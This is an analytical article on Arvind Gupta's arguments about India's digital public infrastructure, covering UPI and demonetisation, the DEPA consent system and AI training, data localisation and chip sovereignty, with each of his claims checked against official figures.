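# Arvind Gupta on AI sovereignty and India's digital public infrastructure

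## Arvind Gupta's career and the rise of India's UPI payments

Arvind Gupta is an Indian technology entrepreneur and former party strategist who co-founded and heads the Digital India Foundation, a technology-policy think tank in New Delhi. From 2010 to 2017 he ran the information-technology department of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which has governed India under Narendra Modi since 2014. He argues for digital sovereignty, meaning that India should keep its essential digital systems running under its own rules, and he now applies this idea to artificial intelligence. His best-known example of what India can build for itself is the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money instantly between accounts at different Indian banks. He is not the former deputy national security adviser or the toy inventor of the same name.

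### From campaign technology to public systems

Gupta studied electronics at the engineering institute IIT-BHU in Varanasi and then computer science and business at the University of Illinois, according to his Ashoka University faculty profile, *Arvind Gupta*. In the early 1990s he was on the research team that developed Mosaic, one of the first web browsers. He later co-founded several start-ups.

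Gupta's political work began in 2010, when the BJP was in opposition and Modi was chief minister of Gujarat. He described it in a podcast interview, the Stimson Center's *Arvind Gupta* (2026). His team gathered survey and local data for individual polling booths, of which he says India has about 1.1 million, and used the data to decide which issues to raise in each place and in which language. The data also helped the party choose candidates. The party raised money online, which was so unusual in 2010 that the payment company asked Gupta for the BJP's refund policy. Donations also showed the party where its volunteers were. Modi spoke by 3D hologram at rallies he could not attend.

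The BJP won 282 seats in 2014, the first single-party majority in thirty years. Gupta credits technology with "at least one third" of that victory. A third of the seats would be 94, and without them the party would have fallen far short of the 272 needed for a majority. Gupta was a campaign manager judging his own campaign, and he gave no method for the estimate. In the same interview, he also credited the party's ideology, its promises and Modi's record in Gujarat.

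Gupta says the campaign taught him how to use technology "at population scale", and that some of this thinking went into India's public systems. He was a founding member of the Indian Software Products Industry Round Table (iSPIRT), a volunteer group that helped design those systems, and he says he worked on them from both inside and outside the government. He was also chief executive of MyGov, the government's platform for collecting citizens' ideas, and announced the end of his term in July 2019 (Press Trust of India, *Arvind Gupta completes tenure as MyGov CEO*, 2019).

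The Digital India Foundation works on technology policy, digital sovereignty and cases where the rules for the digital and physical worlds differ. It also does what Gupta calls digital diplomacy, presenting India's experience to other countries as a success. Ashoka University also lists AI ethics and supply-chain security among the foundation's fields but names no funders. Gupta sits on the board of the Open Network for Digital Commerce, a public-private network for online trade, and advises a venture capital firm, according to Kalaari Capital's *Dr Arvind Gupta*. These roles give him an interest in the subject, and he helped build the Indian model he praises, so his figures are worth checking against other people's.

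### India Stack and the path of a payment

Digital public infrastructure (DPI) consists of shared digital systems for identity, payments and data exchange, on which public bodies and private firms build services. India's version is called India Stack. Gupta counts four parts: a biometric identity number called Aadhaar, electronic checks that let banks verify a new customer's identity, UPI for payments, and DEPA, through which people consent to the sharing of their data.

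More than 1.3 billion Indians hold an Aadhaar number, according to Phenomenal World (2025). The state made enrolment a condition of access to social services. As an example of how companies also benefited, Gupta and the economist Philip Auerswald have cited a new entrant to the mobile market that used India Stack to enrol 108 million customers in 170 days without paper. By their account, reported by Zee Business, the company spent less than a dollar to acquire each customer, compared with an industry norm of 25 dollars.

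The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), a not-for-profit company founded in 2009, operates UPI. Suppose a customer buys vegetables for 150 rupees. The seller displays a printed QR code containing a UPI address, a short name that stands in for an account number. The customer opens a UPI app from a bank or a firm such as Google, scans the code, and enters the amount and a PIN. The app sends the instruction through a partner bank to NPCI's central switch. NPCI finds the account behind the seller's address and asks the customer's bank for the money. That bank checks the PIN and balance, deducts 150 rupees and confirms. NPCI then instructs the seller's bank to credit the seller, and both sides see the result within seconds. The banks settle with one another later, in batches.

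UPI runs on IMPS, an older instant-transfer service, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Rise of a New Era in Digital Payments*, a government booklet with data to June 2021. UPI added payment addresses, which people can share instead of their account details, and interoperability, which lets any UPI app reach an account at any participating bank. Shops need only a printed code to accept payments, not a card terminal.

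### November 2016

UPI was a few months old and hardly used when, on 8 November 2016, Modi cancelled the 500- and 1,000-rupee notes, which made up 86% of India's currency by value. The government wanted to catch counterfeit money and cash hidden from the tax authorities. Holders had to take the notes to a bank, a process that Gupta remembers as lasting about 58 days.

A year later Gupta and Auerswald defended the decision in Harvard Business Review's *How India Is Moving Toward a Digital-First Economy* (2017). They called it "a threshold moment in India's digital transformation" and wrote that others had seen it as a calamity for the economy. As evidence, they cited a government payment system that had grown from 100,000 transactions in October 2016 to 76 million a month a year later, and a finance ministry estimate that the economy was running on $45 billion less cash than before. The article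 disclosed that Gupta was the ruling party's head of technology.

In Zee Business's summary, Gupta and Auerswald argued more broadly that digital change disrupts people's lives whether or not a government leads it. Others might slow it down to limit the harm, but India had chosen to speed it up to promote economic and social inclusion. They argued that India Stack had to be in place before the government could attempt either the note withdrawal or its tax reform. They accepted that the social harm was real and that India still had a long way to go.

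Those costs fell hardest on people who relied on cash. Tavernini (2023) wrote in *India's Digital Revolution at the Mercy of Authoritarianism* that the withdrawal caused panic among informal workers and badly hurt the whole economy. An early assessment published by Brookings praised the innovation in digital payments that followed but concluded that "silver bullets" of this kind do not work.

### Checking the figures

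The numbers in the 2017 article are consistent with official counts. NPCI's *BHIM UPI clocks 76.97 million transactions* gives a total of 76.96 million for October 2017. The official count nearest to the article's starting point, October 2016, is 285,402 transactions in November 2016, from an NPCI table that the blog DataReign reproduced. Cash was short for most of that November, which probably increased UPI use, so the article's figure of 100,000 for October is plausible.

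In 2026 Gupta recalled perhaps half a million UPI payments in November 2016, a million in December and a couple of million the following March. NPCI's table lists about 0.3 million, 2 million and 6.2 million for those months, so his figures make the early growth look slower than it was.

In the interview, published on 5 June 2026, Gupta said that UPI had handled 22 billion transactions "last month". That figure is sound. NPCI's monthly series, in Dataful's *Year and Month wise number of banks live on UPI*, shows 22.35 billion for April and 23.20 billion for May. Growth from 100,000 to 22 billion is a 220,000-fold increase in under ten years. Monthly volumes were higher still later in the year, at 25.47 billion in October and 24.72 billion in November, according to IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026). In the first half of 2026, UPI accounted for 86.7% of all payment transactions in India by number.

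### Did the note withdrawal cause the growth?

Gupta says that the withdrawal "seeded" the idea of digital payment as easy and dependable. There is evidence that it gave digital payments a push. UPI volume rose almost sevenfold between November and December 2016, when cash was scarce. Digital payments of all kinds grew by 55% in the financial year 2016–17, compared with an average of 28% a year over the previous five years, according to an analysis by the government's policy institute NITI Aayog in FICCI's *Digital Payments increase by a whopping 55 per cent in 2016-17* (2017). Cash in circulation fell from around 12% of GDP to 8.8%, partly because India had cancelled most of its notes and was still replacing them.

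In those weeks, however, many more people turned to mobile wallets, apps that hold a prepaid balance, than to UPI. Paytm, the market leader, benefited most, claiming 170 million users and a 435% rise in traffic, according to Brookings. UPI handled 2 million payments in December 2016.

The timing of UPI's growth also fits the cash shortage poorly. After the first jump, monthly volume was flat between January and February 2017, then rose slowly to 11.4 million payments in July. Growth then sped up, with 16.6 million payments in August, 30.8 million in September and 76.8 million in October, many months after the deadline for handing in old notes. DataReign credited more than 30 million of October's payments to Tez, Google's new UPI app, and noted that most UPI apps were rewarding their users. Gupta and Auerswald reported growth by a factor of 760 because they ended their comparison in October.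 If they had ended it in August, the factor would have been about 170.

The yearly totals in the Press Information Bureau booklet show how little of the rise belongs to the period of the withdrawal itself.

| Year to March | UPI transactions | Of which payments to merchants |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 18 million | 2 million |
| 2018 | 915 million | 104 million |
| 2019 | 5.4 billion | 1.1 billion |
| 2020 | 12.5 billion | 4.5 billion |
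| 2021 | 22.3 billion | 9.3 billion |

At its November 2026 pace, UPI processes that first year's volume in about half an hour. When cash disappeared from the shops, hardly any of them accepted UPI.

Smartphones and cheap mobile data were probably the larger cause. Only 17% of Indians owned a smartphone in early 2016, according to Brookings. Gupta and Auerswald themselves wrote in 2017 that India was adding almost 110 million smartphone users a year. Competition among telecom operators made mobile data "almost free", according to the Asia Business Council (2019). UPI had a version for basic phones, but scanning a code in a shop requires a smartphone and a connection, which a shortage of banknotes could not have provided to hundreds of millions of people.

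The pandemic mainly boosted UPI payments to merchants, which more than doubled in number and almost tripled in value in the year to March 2021, as customers and shopkeepers looked for ways to avoid handling cash. Total UPI volume grew by a factor of 1.8 that year, which was slower than the year before. The system was also cheap for merchants to join. By 2021 they had put up more than 100 million UPI codes, whereas India had only 2.5 million devices for taking digital payments before UPI.

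The effect of price is harder to separate from the other causes of UPI's growth, because transfers have almost always been free for users. Banks were already waiving charges in 2017. In January 2020 the government also abolished the merchant discount rate, the fee that merchants pay. UPI had grown almost sixfold in the year to March 2019, so the abolition cannot have started the boom, but it removed a reason for small shops to refuse UPI payments.

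Someone still had to pay for UPI. A. P. Hota, who had run NPCI, warned in 2017 that charges would have to come because UPI "cannot work on subsidy", Entrackr reported. They nearly came in September 2026, when the government announced a merchant fee of 0.4% on payments above 2,000 rupees, according to *Centre sets 0.4% fee on UPI merchant payments above Rs 2,000* (Mondal, 2026). Customers would still pay nothing, and more than 95% of merchant payments would stay exempt because they are too small. Customers' banks would receive 40% of the fees, payment gateways 30% and the apps 20%.

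Opposition parties called the fee a tax. NPCI postponed it until after the Diwali festival two days before it was due to start, according to The Hitavada's *MDR on UPI transactions deferred No new date announced* (2026). Merchants were still waiting for a date on 10 November, according to IANS's *Merchants await clarity on UPI MDR rollout after Diwali* (2026). Gupta presents UPI as proof that public systems and private firms can work together at enormous scale, but India has yet to settle who pays for that arrangement.

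In the Press Information Bureau's booklet, the government claims only that the note withdrawal sped up the move to digital payments by two to three years. It attributes the boom itself to near-universal bank accounts, the spread of smartphones and cheap payment systems. The booklet gives no calculation for the two-to-three-year estimate, but the order of importance looks right. The cash shortage brought UPI its first few million payments and may have formed lasting habits. Phones, cheap data, free transfers and the entry of large technology companies explain the growth from millions of payments to billions far better. National totals are not detailed enough to measure each factor's contribution more precisely.

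### Did it flush out untaxed cash?

Gupta's second claim, made in 2026, is that the withdrawal "basically flushed out all the unaccounted for black money, fake currency". The original theory was that people with illegal cash would not dare take it to a bank and would be left with worthless notes. If so, a large share of the old notes should never have come back.

The Reserve Bank of India reported in 2017 that nearly 99% of the cancelled currency had returned to the banks, according to Counterview (2017), which quoted a critical article in Harvard Business Review. Owners of hidden cash had sold it at a discount to brokers, who spread it among many people to deposit in sums too small to attract an audit. The plan to make illegal cash worthless therefore mostly failed.

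Gupta and Auerswald (2019), in *Viewpoint*, later made a weaker claim, that the withdrawal had made money less anonymous and easier to trace because all of it had to pass through a bank. This claim holds up, since bank deposits leave a record that cash kept at home does not. But a record only helps if an official follows it up, and the brokers' method was designed to prevent that. To show that the withdrawal caught tax evaders, one would need to know how much tax the authorities recovered from the deposits, which neither the share of notes returned nor the growth of UPI measures.

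The 2019 article was more cautious in other ways. It conceded that many Indians still relied on cash, although banks had issued a billion debit cards. It described some of the change since 2017 as "reactive and corrective" and said that no single measure could make so large a country cashless. In the 2026 interview, Gupta dropped these qualifications and returned to the stronger claim.

Gupta and Auerswald's estimate of the cash saved also changed, from 45 billion dollars to 33 billion. The first figure compared the cash in use with the amount before the withdrawal. For the second, they extended the twenty-year growth trend of India's currency past 2016 and subtracted the actual amount from the projected one. By that method, India could have more cash in use than before the withdrawal and still appear to have saved 33 billion dollars' worth. The second figure also includes the effect of everything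 else that slowed demand for notes after 2016, including UPI growth unrelated to the withdrawal.

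## India's consent system for data as a model for governing AI

Gupta regards the consent system DEPA (Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture) as the central part of India Stack. In the Stimson Center interview, he used the example of a borrower who gives personal data to "bank A" to get better credit. Bank A may use the data to assess the loan, but it "cannot go and tie up with Google" or another American partner and give it the data. He calls DEPA a techno-legal framework, meaning that software enforces some of its rules and law has to enforce the rest.

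iSPIRT, the volunteer group that Gupta helped to found, conceived DEPA in 2016, according to iSPIRT's *DEPA is India's structural response to AI's prevailing political economy*. The government's policy institute published it for discussion four years later as NITI Aayog's *Data Empowerment And Protection Architecture* (2020), with thanks to iSPIRT for preparing the paper. The system went live in 2021, in finance only.

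### A loan, step by step

Suppose a shopkeeper asks bank A for a loan. She has no property to pledge, but her account at another bank shows steady takings.

Bank A sends a request to an account aggregator, a company that the Reserve Bank of India licenses to carry financial data between institutions. The request states which accounts bank A wants to see, for what period and purpose, how often it will fetch the data and how long it will keep them. The shopkeeper reads these terms in the aggregator's app and accepts or refuses. If she accepts, the aggregator produces a digitally signed record of her consent and sends it to her own bank. That bank checks the record, encrypts her statements so that only bank A can open them, and sends them to bank A through the aggregator. Bank A then runs the statements through its credit model and makes an offer. If she later withdraws her consent, bank A can't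 fetch any more data.

The aggregator never sees her balance. Legal Wires describes it as a data-blind pipeline that cannot read, store or make money from the data it carries.

Software does much of the enforcement. Her bank's system will reject a request that lacks a valid consent record, arrives after the consent has expired or asks for statements outside the agreed period. Encryption keeps the aggregator from reading her data, and regulation supports this protection. The Reserve Bank of India (2025) has issued binding directions for aggregators, and stated in a related draft that a customer's information "shall not be the property of the Account Aggregator".

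Once bank A has decrypted the statements, however, the software cannot stop it from keeping them beyond the agreed date or copying them to an advertising company. The limit on purpose, the duty to delete and the bar on Google in Gupta's example are all legal promises, so they protect the data only to the extent that they are enforced.

### The law behind the promise

Parliament passed India's general law on personal data, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, in August 2023, but the government issued the detailed rules only in November 2025. The provisions on the Data Protection Board, the new regulator, took effect immediately, according to Bar and Bench's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025*. The main duties and penalties begin on 13 May 2027, according to Rijo's *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* (2026).

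The consent manager comes between those dates. It is a company through which people will be able to give, review and withdraw consent across many apps and websites. AZB & Partners' *Consent Managers under India's DPDP Act and DPDP Rules* (2026) traces the idea to DEPA and the account aggregators, so this step would take Gupta's model beyond finance. Since 13 November 2026, Indian companies with a net worth of at least 20 million rupees have been able to apply to the Data Protection Board for registration. The board had no chair and no members on 14 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). The ministry had advertised the posts in May.

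Until the main duties take effect, the shopkeeper depends for protection on the Reserve Bank's supervision of lenders, older law and her contract with bank A. When Gupta says the bank "cannot" pass her data to Google, he is describing what the system should prevent once it is finished.

Even so, an Indian consent manager will owe its duties to the individual, whereas the consent tools on European websites, as Rijo points out, work for the company that installs them. This difference favours Gupta's case.

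### Data for development

Gupta discusses DEPA as part of a comparison of national data models. The American model, he says, is "data for capitalization", in which companies collect data to make money. The Chinese model is data for surveillance, and India's is "data for development", which uses technology to bring the poorest people into the economy. He jokingly adds a European model, data for regulation, in which governments make money by regulating technology companies. He considers the American and Chinese models top-down and the Indian one bottom-up. India, in his account, wants 500 big start-ups building on shared public systems instead of five or ten giants.

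Gupta's best evidence is the 550 million bank accounts India has opened with no minimum balance. Aadhaar and electronic customer checks made it cheap for banks to sign up people with little money, and an advertising company would have had little reason to build such a system.

But the systems are "bottom-up" more in whom they are meant to reach than in how India introduced them. The state tied Aadhaar to social services and withdrew most banknotes by decree. Development is also hard to separate from capitalisation. Asked how India could create value from its data, Gupta chose credit scoring, and he remarked that companies in both India and the United States want to lend more. Bank A hopes to profit from the shopkeeper's statements, but DEPA lets her decide whether the bank sees them and lets a small lender ask for them on the same terms as a large one.

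The label for China is accurate about the state's reach but incomplete, and Gupta himself amended it to "capitalism plus surveillance". China also has a development policy of its own. It wants factories and hospitals to trade data, and is building markets for industrial and public data. The Shanghai Data Exchange lists hundreds of datasets for sale, from logistics flows to medical imaging, according to The Pioneer's *While India builds data centres, China is building data markets*, and Chinese officials expect the national data market to reach 60 trillion yuan by 2030.

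The comparison is harshest on Europe, even allowing for the joke. Since 2018, EU law has required banks to share a customer's payment-account data with licensed firms when the customer asks, much as happens in the shopkeeper's loan. India's system refines this by using an intermediary that cannot read the data.

Gupta's broader point, that the world has choices besides the American and Chinese ones, has more support. A Carnegie Endowment volume makes the same argument from case studies of India and South Korea, and suggests that India is one of several countries working out an alternative. The four labels are a weak classification because each names one motive in a system that has several. A fairer comparison would look at who can obtain a person's data, whether that person can refuse, and who punishes misuse. India does well at letting people refuse in finance, but has yet to show much on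 punishing misuse.

### From data to models

Gupta calls AI "the new battleground" for control over data. But DEPA was designed to govern the movement of data, and many of the risks of AI arise after the data has been shared. The shopkeeper's consent determines whether bank A's credit model may use her statements, but not whether the model gives lower scores to shopkeepers from her district, whether the bank must explain a refusal, or who is responsible for a mistake.

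Consent also gives people less control over their data once a model has been trained on it, and iSPIRT itself concludes that consent is "permission, not protection". A customer can revoke a lender's access to a bank statement, but if a developer has already trained a model on that statement, its influence is spread across billions of parameters, and there is no reliable way to remove it without retraining the model from scratch. Models also memorise some of their training data, and attackers have extracted names, phone numbers and medical discussions from them.

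India's technology ministry prepared DEPA for AI Training, a draft framework, with iSPIRT and unveiled it on 30 October 2026. The framework is meant to let start-ups and researchers train models on data that hospitals, banks and public agencies now keep to themselves, according to Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026). Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's chief scientific adviser, said at the launch that the model travels to the data, as reported in Business Standard's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026).

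In practice, a hospital would offer a dataset with names and identity numbers removed. A developer would sign a machine-readable contract stating the permitted use, then send its model into a secure computing environment. The model would train there, and the developer would never receive the raw records.

Someone can often identify a patient from the details that remain after names are removed from records. The framework therefore adds differential privacy, which introduces random noise into training. If two datasets differ only in one patient's record, the probability of any given training result from one may be at most *e*^ε times its probability from the other, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so an outsider who studies the model learns almost nothing about whether the patient was in the data. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7. Every training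 run uses up part of a fixed privacy budget, and ten runs at ε = 0.1 can add up to ε = 1.

This is a stronger protection than a signature on a consent form, but the noise obscures real patterns along with personal details. It most affects patterns among small groups, which are based on few records, so a model for a rare disease or a small community may perform worse.

The training framework also does not rely on individual consent, which Gupta puts at the centre of DEPA. The loan system moves one person's data with that person's consent, whereas the training framework uses de-identified data in bulk. iSPIRT defends the change with a Canadian stroke registry that in 2004 required every patient's individual consent. In hospital, 6.9% of the patients who consented died, compared with 21.7% of those who did not consent, so the registry missed many of the sickest. iSPIRT argues that a cancer model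 that relied on individual consent could miss India's rural poor in the same way, but accepts that developers must still obtain consent where the law requires it. The Canadian figures are a good reason not to rely on consent alone for medical research, but a weaker one for commercial lending, where customers may have sound reasons to keep their records out of a credit model.

A related scheme covers models already in use. According to iSPIRT's *DEPA Private Inferencing*, financial firms ran more than two million queries on private customer data within two weeks without exposing the data to one another. This is evidence that the method works at some scale, but it doesn't show whether the answers were right.

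The rules for what a model may do therefore have to come from elsewhere. India has no single AI statute, according to Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). It has government guidelines, which the Press Information Bureau describes as principle-based and techno-legal, and new bodies, including an AI Safety Institute.

Gupta's interview appeared almost five months before the training framework, and in it he discussed DEPA only as a system for consent and the protection of personal data, so none of this should count as his own programme. He is also not responsible for the government white paper of December 2025 that treated AI infrastructure as a shared resource. That proposal extends the logic of India Stack to AI development by letting developers share costly facilities. Like the training framework, it would let more people make models, but it would not settle how those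 models should behave.

Gupta's own example of Indian AI is Bhashini, a public translation system that he calls "our own Indian AI stack". The government uses it to translate Modi's speeches into other Indian languages and has tried it live. "Sometimes it has worked, sometimes it has not worked," Gupta said. The concern here is whether a listener in Tamil Nadu gets an accurate translation of Modi's Hindi, not consent, since the speech is public. Gupta's safeguard is a clear notice that an AI tool produced the translation. This rule at least covers the system's output, which DEPA does not, but listeners still would not know which sentences were mistranslated.

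### Digital diplomacy

The government also promotes India's model abroad, as Gupta's foundation does through its digital diplomacy. The government's guidelines are meant to make India a global leader in responsible AI governance, and Sood described DEPA at the October launch as India's contribution to global science diplomacy.

The largest event at which Gupta made this claim was the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first major global AI summit in the Global South. Rodriguez's *Shaping a Pro-Human AI Future*, an event report for the Global Solutions Initiative, a policy organisation that co-hosted several sessions, says more than 600,000 people took part. Gupta spoke on a panel about how to build digital infrastructure that serves the public interest, alongside speakers from the UN Development Programme and the Project Liberty Institute. The Global Solutions Initiative's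 *Building Trust* lists the session as an official summit event.

Rodriguez reports that the panel agreed that democratic values cannot be added to digital infrastructure after it is built, and that designers should treat transparency, accountability and openness as core requirements from the start. He quotes no individual speaker on this point, so it is not evidence of what Gupta said.

DEPA itself meets that standard only in part. The Reserve Bank created the licence for account aggregators in 2016, five years before the system opened, and the system is designed so that aggregators cannot read the data they pass on. But India is retrofitting the rules for the companies that receive the data. The general duties and penalties will take effect almost six years after the first consented transfers, and the regulator still lacks members.

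The summit showed that India can bring the world's AI policymakers together, but it is less certain that other developing countries will follow its model. Rodriguez's organisation interviewed senior policymakers in more than a dozen middle powers, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa, and found governments building their own political philosophies into their digital systems. These governments may borrow parts of India Stack without accepting Indian leadership. In *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order*, Xavier also notes growing strains in Indian democracy and expects the Trump administration to see India more as a market than as a partner in writing democratic rules for technology.

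### The critics and the defenders

Critics most directly dispute Gupta's description of the Indian model as inclusive. When people need an identity number to get food rations or a pension, a failed fingerprint match or a database error hurts poor families most. DEPA carries a milder form of the same risk. People without a smartphone or digital records have nothing to send through an aggregator, which may count against them if lenders come to expect such records. Borrowers who urgently need money also find it hard to refuse a lender's terms.

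Gupta would reply by pointing to the 550 million accounts, most of which belong to people banks had previously ignored. This is a serious reply, since the old paper system quietly excluded far more people. But the number of accounts shows only how many people the system has reached, and judging it fairly also requires knowing how often it fails them afterwards.

Accountability is the harder objection to answer. *The consent that was not* (Singh, 2026) observes that the data protection law allows organisations to process personal data without consent for a long list of "legitimate uses", including employment and state welfare. Singh argues that each exception looks reasonable but that together they could undo the consent requirement. The Act also excludes publicly available personal data, as the consultancy EY notes, and web pages are a main source of training data for language models. *India's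 Data Protection Act* (Garg, 2025) asks whether the law will serve state surveillance, given that the government has used sedition and anti-terrorism laws against dissent. *The Quiet Violence of Surveillance Developmentalism* (Dash, 2025) goes further and contends that India built its digital systems "not to profit from users but to govern them". If that is right, the same database can serve both development and surveillance.

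Defenders answer that no modern state could run on consent alone. Singh acknowledges the point, since a hospital cannot delay emergency treatment to collect a signature. The technology lawyer Rahul Matthan, in Article 14's *Data Breach Is A Fact Of Life In An Increasingly Digital World*, praises India's systems as a new approach to data governance and argues that nobody can eliminate breaches, only limit the damage. Both replies have merit, but they make an independent regulator more necessary. If the state may use data without asking and some leaks are inevitable, someone outside the government has to check whether each use was justified and whether each leak could have been avoided, which the Data Protection Board currently cannot do.

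Another concern is private influence over public systems. iSPIRT is a private group, yet it prepared the 2020 draft for a government institute and the 2026 handbook with a ministry. The digital-rights organisation SFLC.in welcomed the longer consultation on the 2020 draft and insisted that such important frameworks need one. But *Digitalisation, AI and Society*, a paper hosted by Ashoka University, noted that the aggregator system rested on a document still in draft. Bankers and AI executives joined officials at the handbook's launch, but the reported line-up included no comparable place for the patients and borrowers whose records would train the models.

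According to iSPIRT, critics of the handbook have argued that it benefits institutions and model builders and overlooks individuals. iSPIRT replies that one person's data is worth almost nothing alone, and that the handbook provides for data collaboratives, groups that could bargain with AI companies on behalf of many people. Because the system would meter every training run, it could also support royalties or give a public hospital priority access to treatments its data helped to produce. But iSPIRT also says that public infrastructure does not impose a single business model. The framework would allow such payments but not require them, so the hospitals and banks that hold the data would decide how much, if anything, reached the people described in it.

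## Control over data, chips and networks

Gupta defines digital sovereignty by whether the sectors India treats as critical keep working when links abroad fail. If a conflict broke out in the Middle East, or if the connections between American data centres and India went down, "my financial sector should keep working nonetheless", he told the Stimson Center. He accepts foreign companies developing the software, provided that "final control of the whole stack" lies with the Indian business that runs it or with the government. The stack, as he uses the word, runs from chips through telecom networks and data centres to applications.

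A system that can survive a cut cable may still be under someone else's control. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned it. Nayara's offices and staff were in India, and its cables were working. Microsoft restored the services after Nayara went to the Delhi High Court.

### Where payment records may go

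Finance is Gupta's main example. He says financial data has to stay in India, although "it can be mirrored and used for analytics outside". The claim about mirroring and analytics abroad is wrong for most payments.

On 6 April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India gave payment companies six months to move all their payment data into systems located only in India. The order did not mention processing abroad, according to Scroll.in's *Payments can be processed abroad but data should be stored in India*, and companies asked what it allowed. The bank replied in June 2019 with a list of questions and answers, *Storage of Payment System Data*.

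If a customer in Mumbai pays a local restaurant with a card from an American network, the network may process the payment in Singapore. It must then bring the data back to India and delete the Singapore copy within 24 hours or one business day, whichever is sooner. It can't keep a copy there for analysis or for settling later disputes. To settle a dispute, its staff must fetch the record from India. If the same customer pays a hotel in Paris, the network may keep a copy of the Indian part of the transaction abroad, so Gupta's description is accurate for this cross-border payment but not for the domestic one.

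The rules for some other records are looser than he suggests. Banks that already had permission to store banking data abroad, most of them foreign, may continue to do so, except for domestic payment data.

### What local storage secures

Gupta argues for keeping data in India to ensure continuity and to give investigators access to it. He hints at a third reason, bargaining power, when he calls India the data capital of the world.

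Local storage helps investigators most. Gupta wants Indian officials to be able to pursue fraud and money laundering without needing permission from abroad, and the 2018 order had the same purpose. The Reserve Bank wanted "unfettered supervisory access", according to AZB & Partners' *RBI Clarification on the circular on storage of payment system data* (2019). If the records are in Mumbai, an Indian court can order the company to hand them over. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, however, American courts can also order American companies to produce data they control, wherever they store it.

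Keeping payments running takes more than storing data in India. If the cable to Singapore failed, the American card network would still have its Indian records, but it could not approve new payments until it moved processing to India, a step the Reserve Bank has never required. UPI is safer because NPCI runs the central switch. In ThePrint's *India is mistaking data localisation for digital sovereignty* (2026), Suresh Prabhu, a former cabinet minister, and Shobhit Mathur, a university vice-chancellor, argue more broadly that control belongs to whoever holds the encryption keys, issues the updates and can shut the system down, wherever the server is located.

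Data localisation adds least to India's bargaining power. A foreign company that stores its data in Mumbai still owns its software and can still decline to share what it learns from the data. India's leverage comes from its billion internet users and its power to refuse companies access to them. Localisation can even become a concession in trade negotiations. The Reserve Bank's 2019 clarification of its localisation rule came a week after the commerce ministry said the bank would look into concerns that the rule was too strict. Tech Policy Press' *India's Search for Digital Sovereignty* describes trade negotiations as a force pulling India away from technological sovereignty.

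### A score out of 100

Gupta put India's progress at "probably 40, 50" out of 100 and that of the United States at about 60. He said no country reaches 100 and the most any can hope for is about 90. Even the United States relies on engineers in India, factories in Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands.

Gupta did not say how he calculated his scores, and the ranking depends on the method. As an illustration, India might get 10 for chips, 60 for data and 80 for talent, and the United States 70, 80 and 40. These marks are invented, but weighting them equally gives totals close to Gupta's.

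| Weight on chips / data / talent | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 50 | 63 |
| 50 / 25 / 25 | 40 | 65 |
| 25 / 50 / 25 | 53 | 68 |
| 20 / 20 / 60 | 62 | 54 |

The two countries tie if talent gets half the weight, and India leads if talent gets more. India is far behind if chips are weighted heavily, as someone worried about export bans would do. The gap is much smaller or disappears for someone whose concern is who can repair and rewrite the software.

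An average also fits Gupta's definition badly, because a payment system needs chips, networks, data and engineers all at once. Extra engineers can't make up for servers that a foreign company has switched off. The lowest score therefore matters more than the average in judging whether finance would keep working. In the invented figures, the lowest score is 10 for India and 40 for the United States.

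Dependencies also differ in how quickly a cutoff does harm. If America stopped selling chips to India tomorrow, the ones already in Indian data centres would keep running for years, whereas a supplier that withdraws a cloud service can stop a business the same day. Gupta's single number doesn't show this difference, because it counts both dependencies simply as missing points.

### Everyday chips first

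Gupta would have India start by making simple memory and the chips used in cars, televisions, phones and security cameras. He calls this "an easier substitution" than building a rival to the H100, the Nvidia processor that became the standard for training AI models. An Indian equivalent "will happen eventually", he says. He argues that India imports everyday chips in huge numbers and that making them would create jobs. He also worries about security, because chips now go into every car and fridge. He wants India to make these chips or, where it can't, to certify that they contain no malware or backdoor.

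The manufacturing case for this order is strong. Everyday chips use production methods that the industry mastered more than a decade ago, and so will India's first big chip factory, which Tata Electronics is building at Dholera in Gujarat. Taiwan's TSMC makes the H100 with a far more advanced process that only a few companies can match. The Dholera factory should eventually process 50,000 silicon wafers a month, according to IANS's *India targets indigenous GPU development in 2 years to boost semiconductor ambitions* (2026). By November 2026 the government had approved 12 chip projects, and five were in commercial production, up from three in August.

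Gupta cites the phone industry as a precedent. He says India now makes 95% of its Android phones and began making iPhones only three or four years ago. The iPhone date is wrong, since Apple's contractor Wistron was assembling them in Bengaluru in 2017. The precedent is also limited, because assembling a phone from imported chips takes far less skill than making the chips.

The government has started on advanced chips without waiting for simpler ones to be ready. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the technology ministry, told an interviewer in November that India aims to develop its own graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI computing, within about 24 months, though he admitted this would be complex. Unless India acquires a much more advanced factory by then, it will have to have the chip made abroad.

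### Is compute the bottleneck?

Others would put AI chips first. At the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, Sunil Gupta (not to be confused with Arvind Gupta) called the shortage of GPUs the core obstacle to sovereign AI, according to Digital Watch's *India's AI Future Sovereign Infrastructure and Innovation at Scale*. He runs the cloud company Yotta, which rents out GPUs, so he has a commercial interest in this view.

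Arvind Gupta does not appear to have made a detailed proposal on domestic AI compute. In the interview he said only that the problem of data centres was "getting solved". Data-centre capacity has grown from 375 megawatts in 2020 to about 1,575, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Semiconductor and AI Revolution* (2026).

The government's answer is the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme of about 104 billion rupees, or 1.2 billion dollars. It pays private companies to offer GPUs to researchers and start-ups for about 65 rupees an hour. International cloud companies charge 325 to 363 rupees an hour for an A100, an older Nvidia chip, according to the Centre for Society and Policy (2026) at the Indian Institute of Science. Amazon's cloud business helped fund the Centre's project. The mission's pool passed 45,000 GPUs in June 2026, up from about 38,000 in February. A trade report,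 *MeitY adds 24000 GPUs to strengthen AI innovation*, gives 62,000, but the government's lower count is safer.

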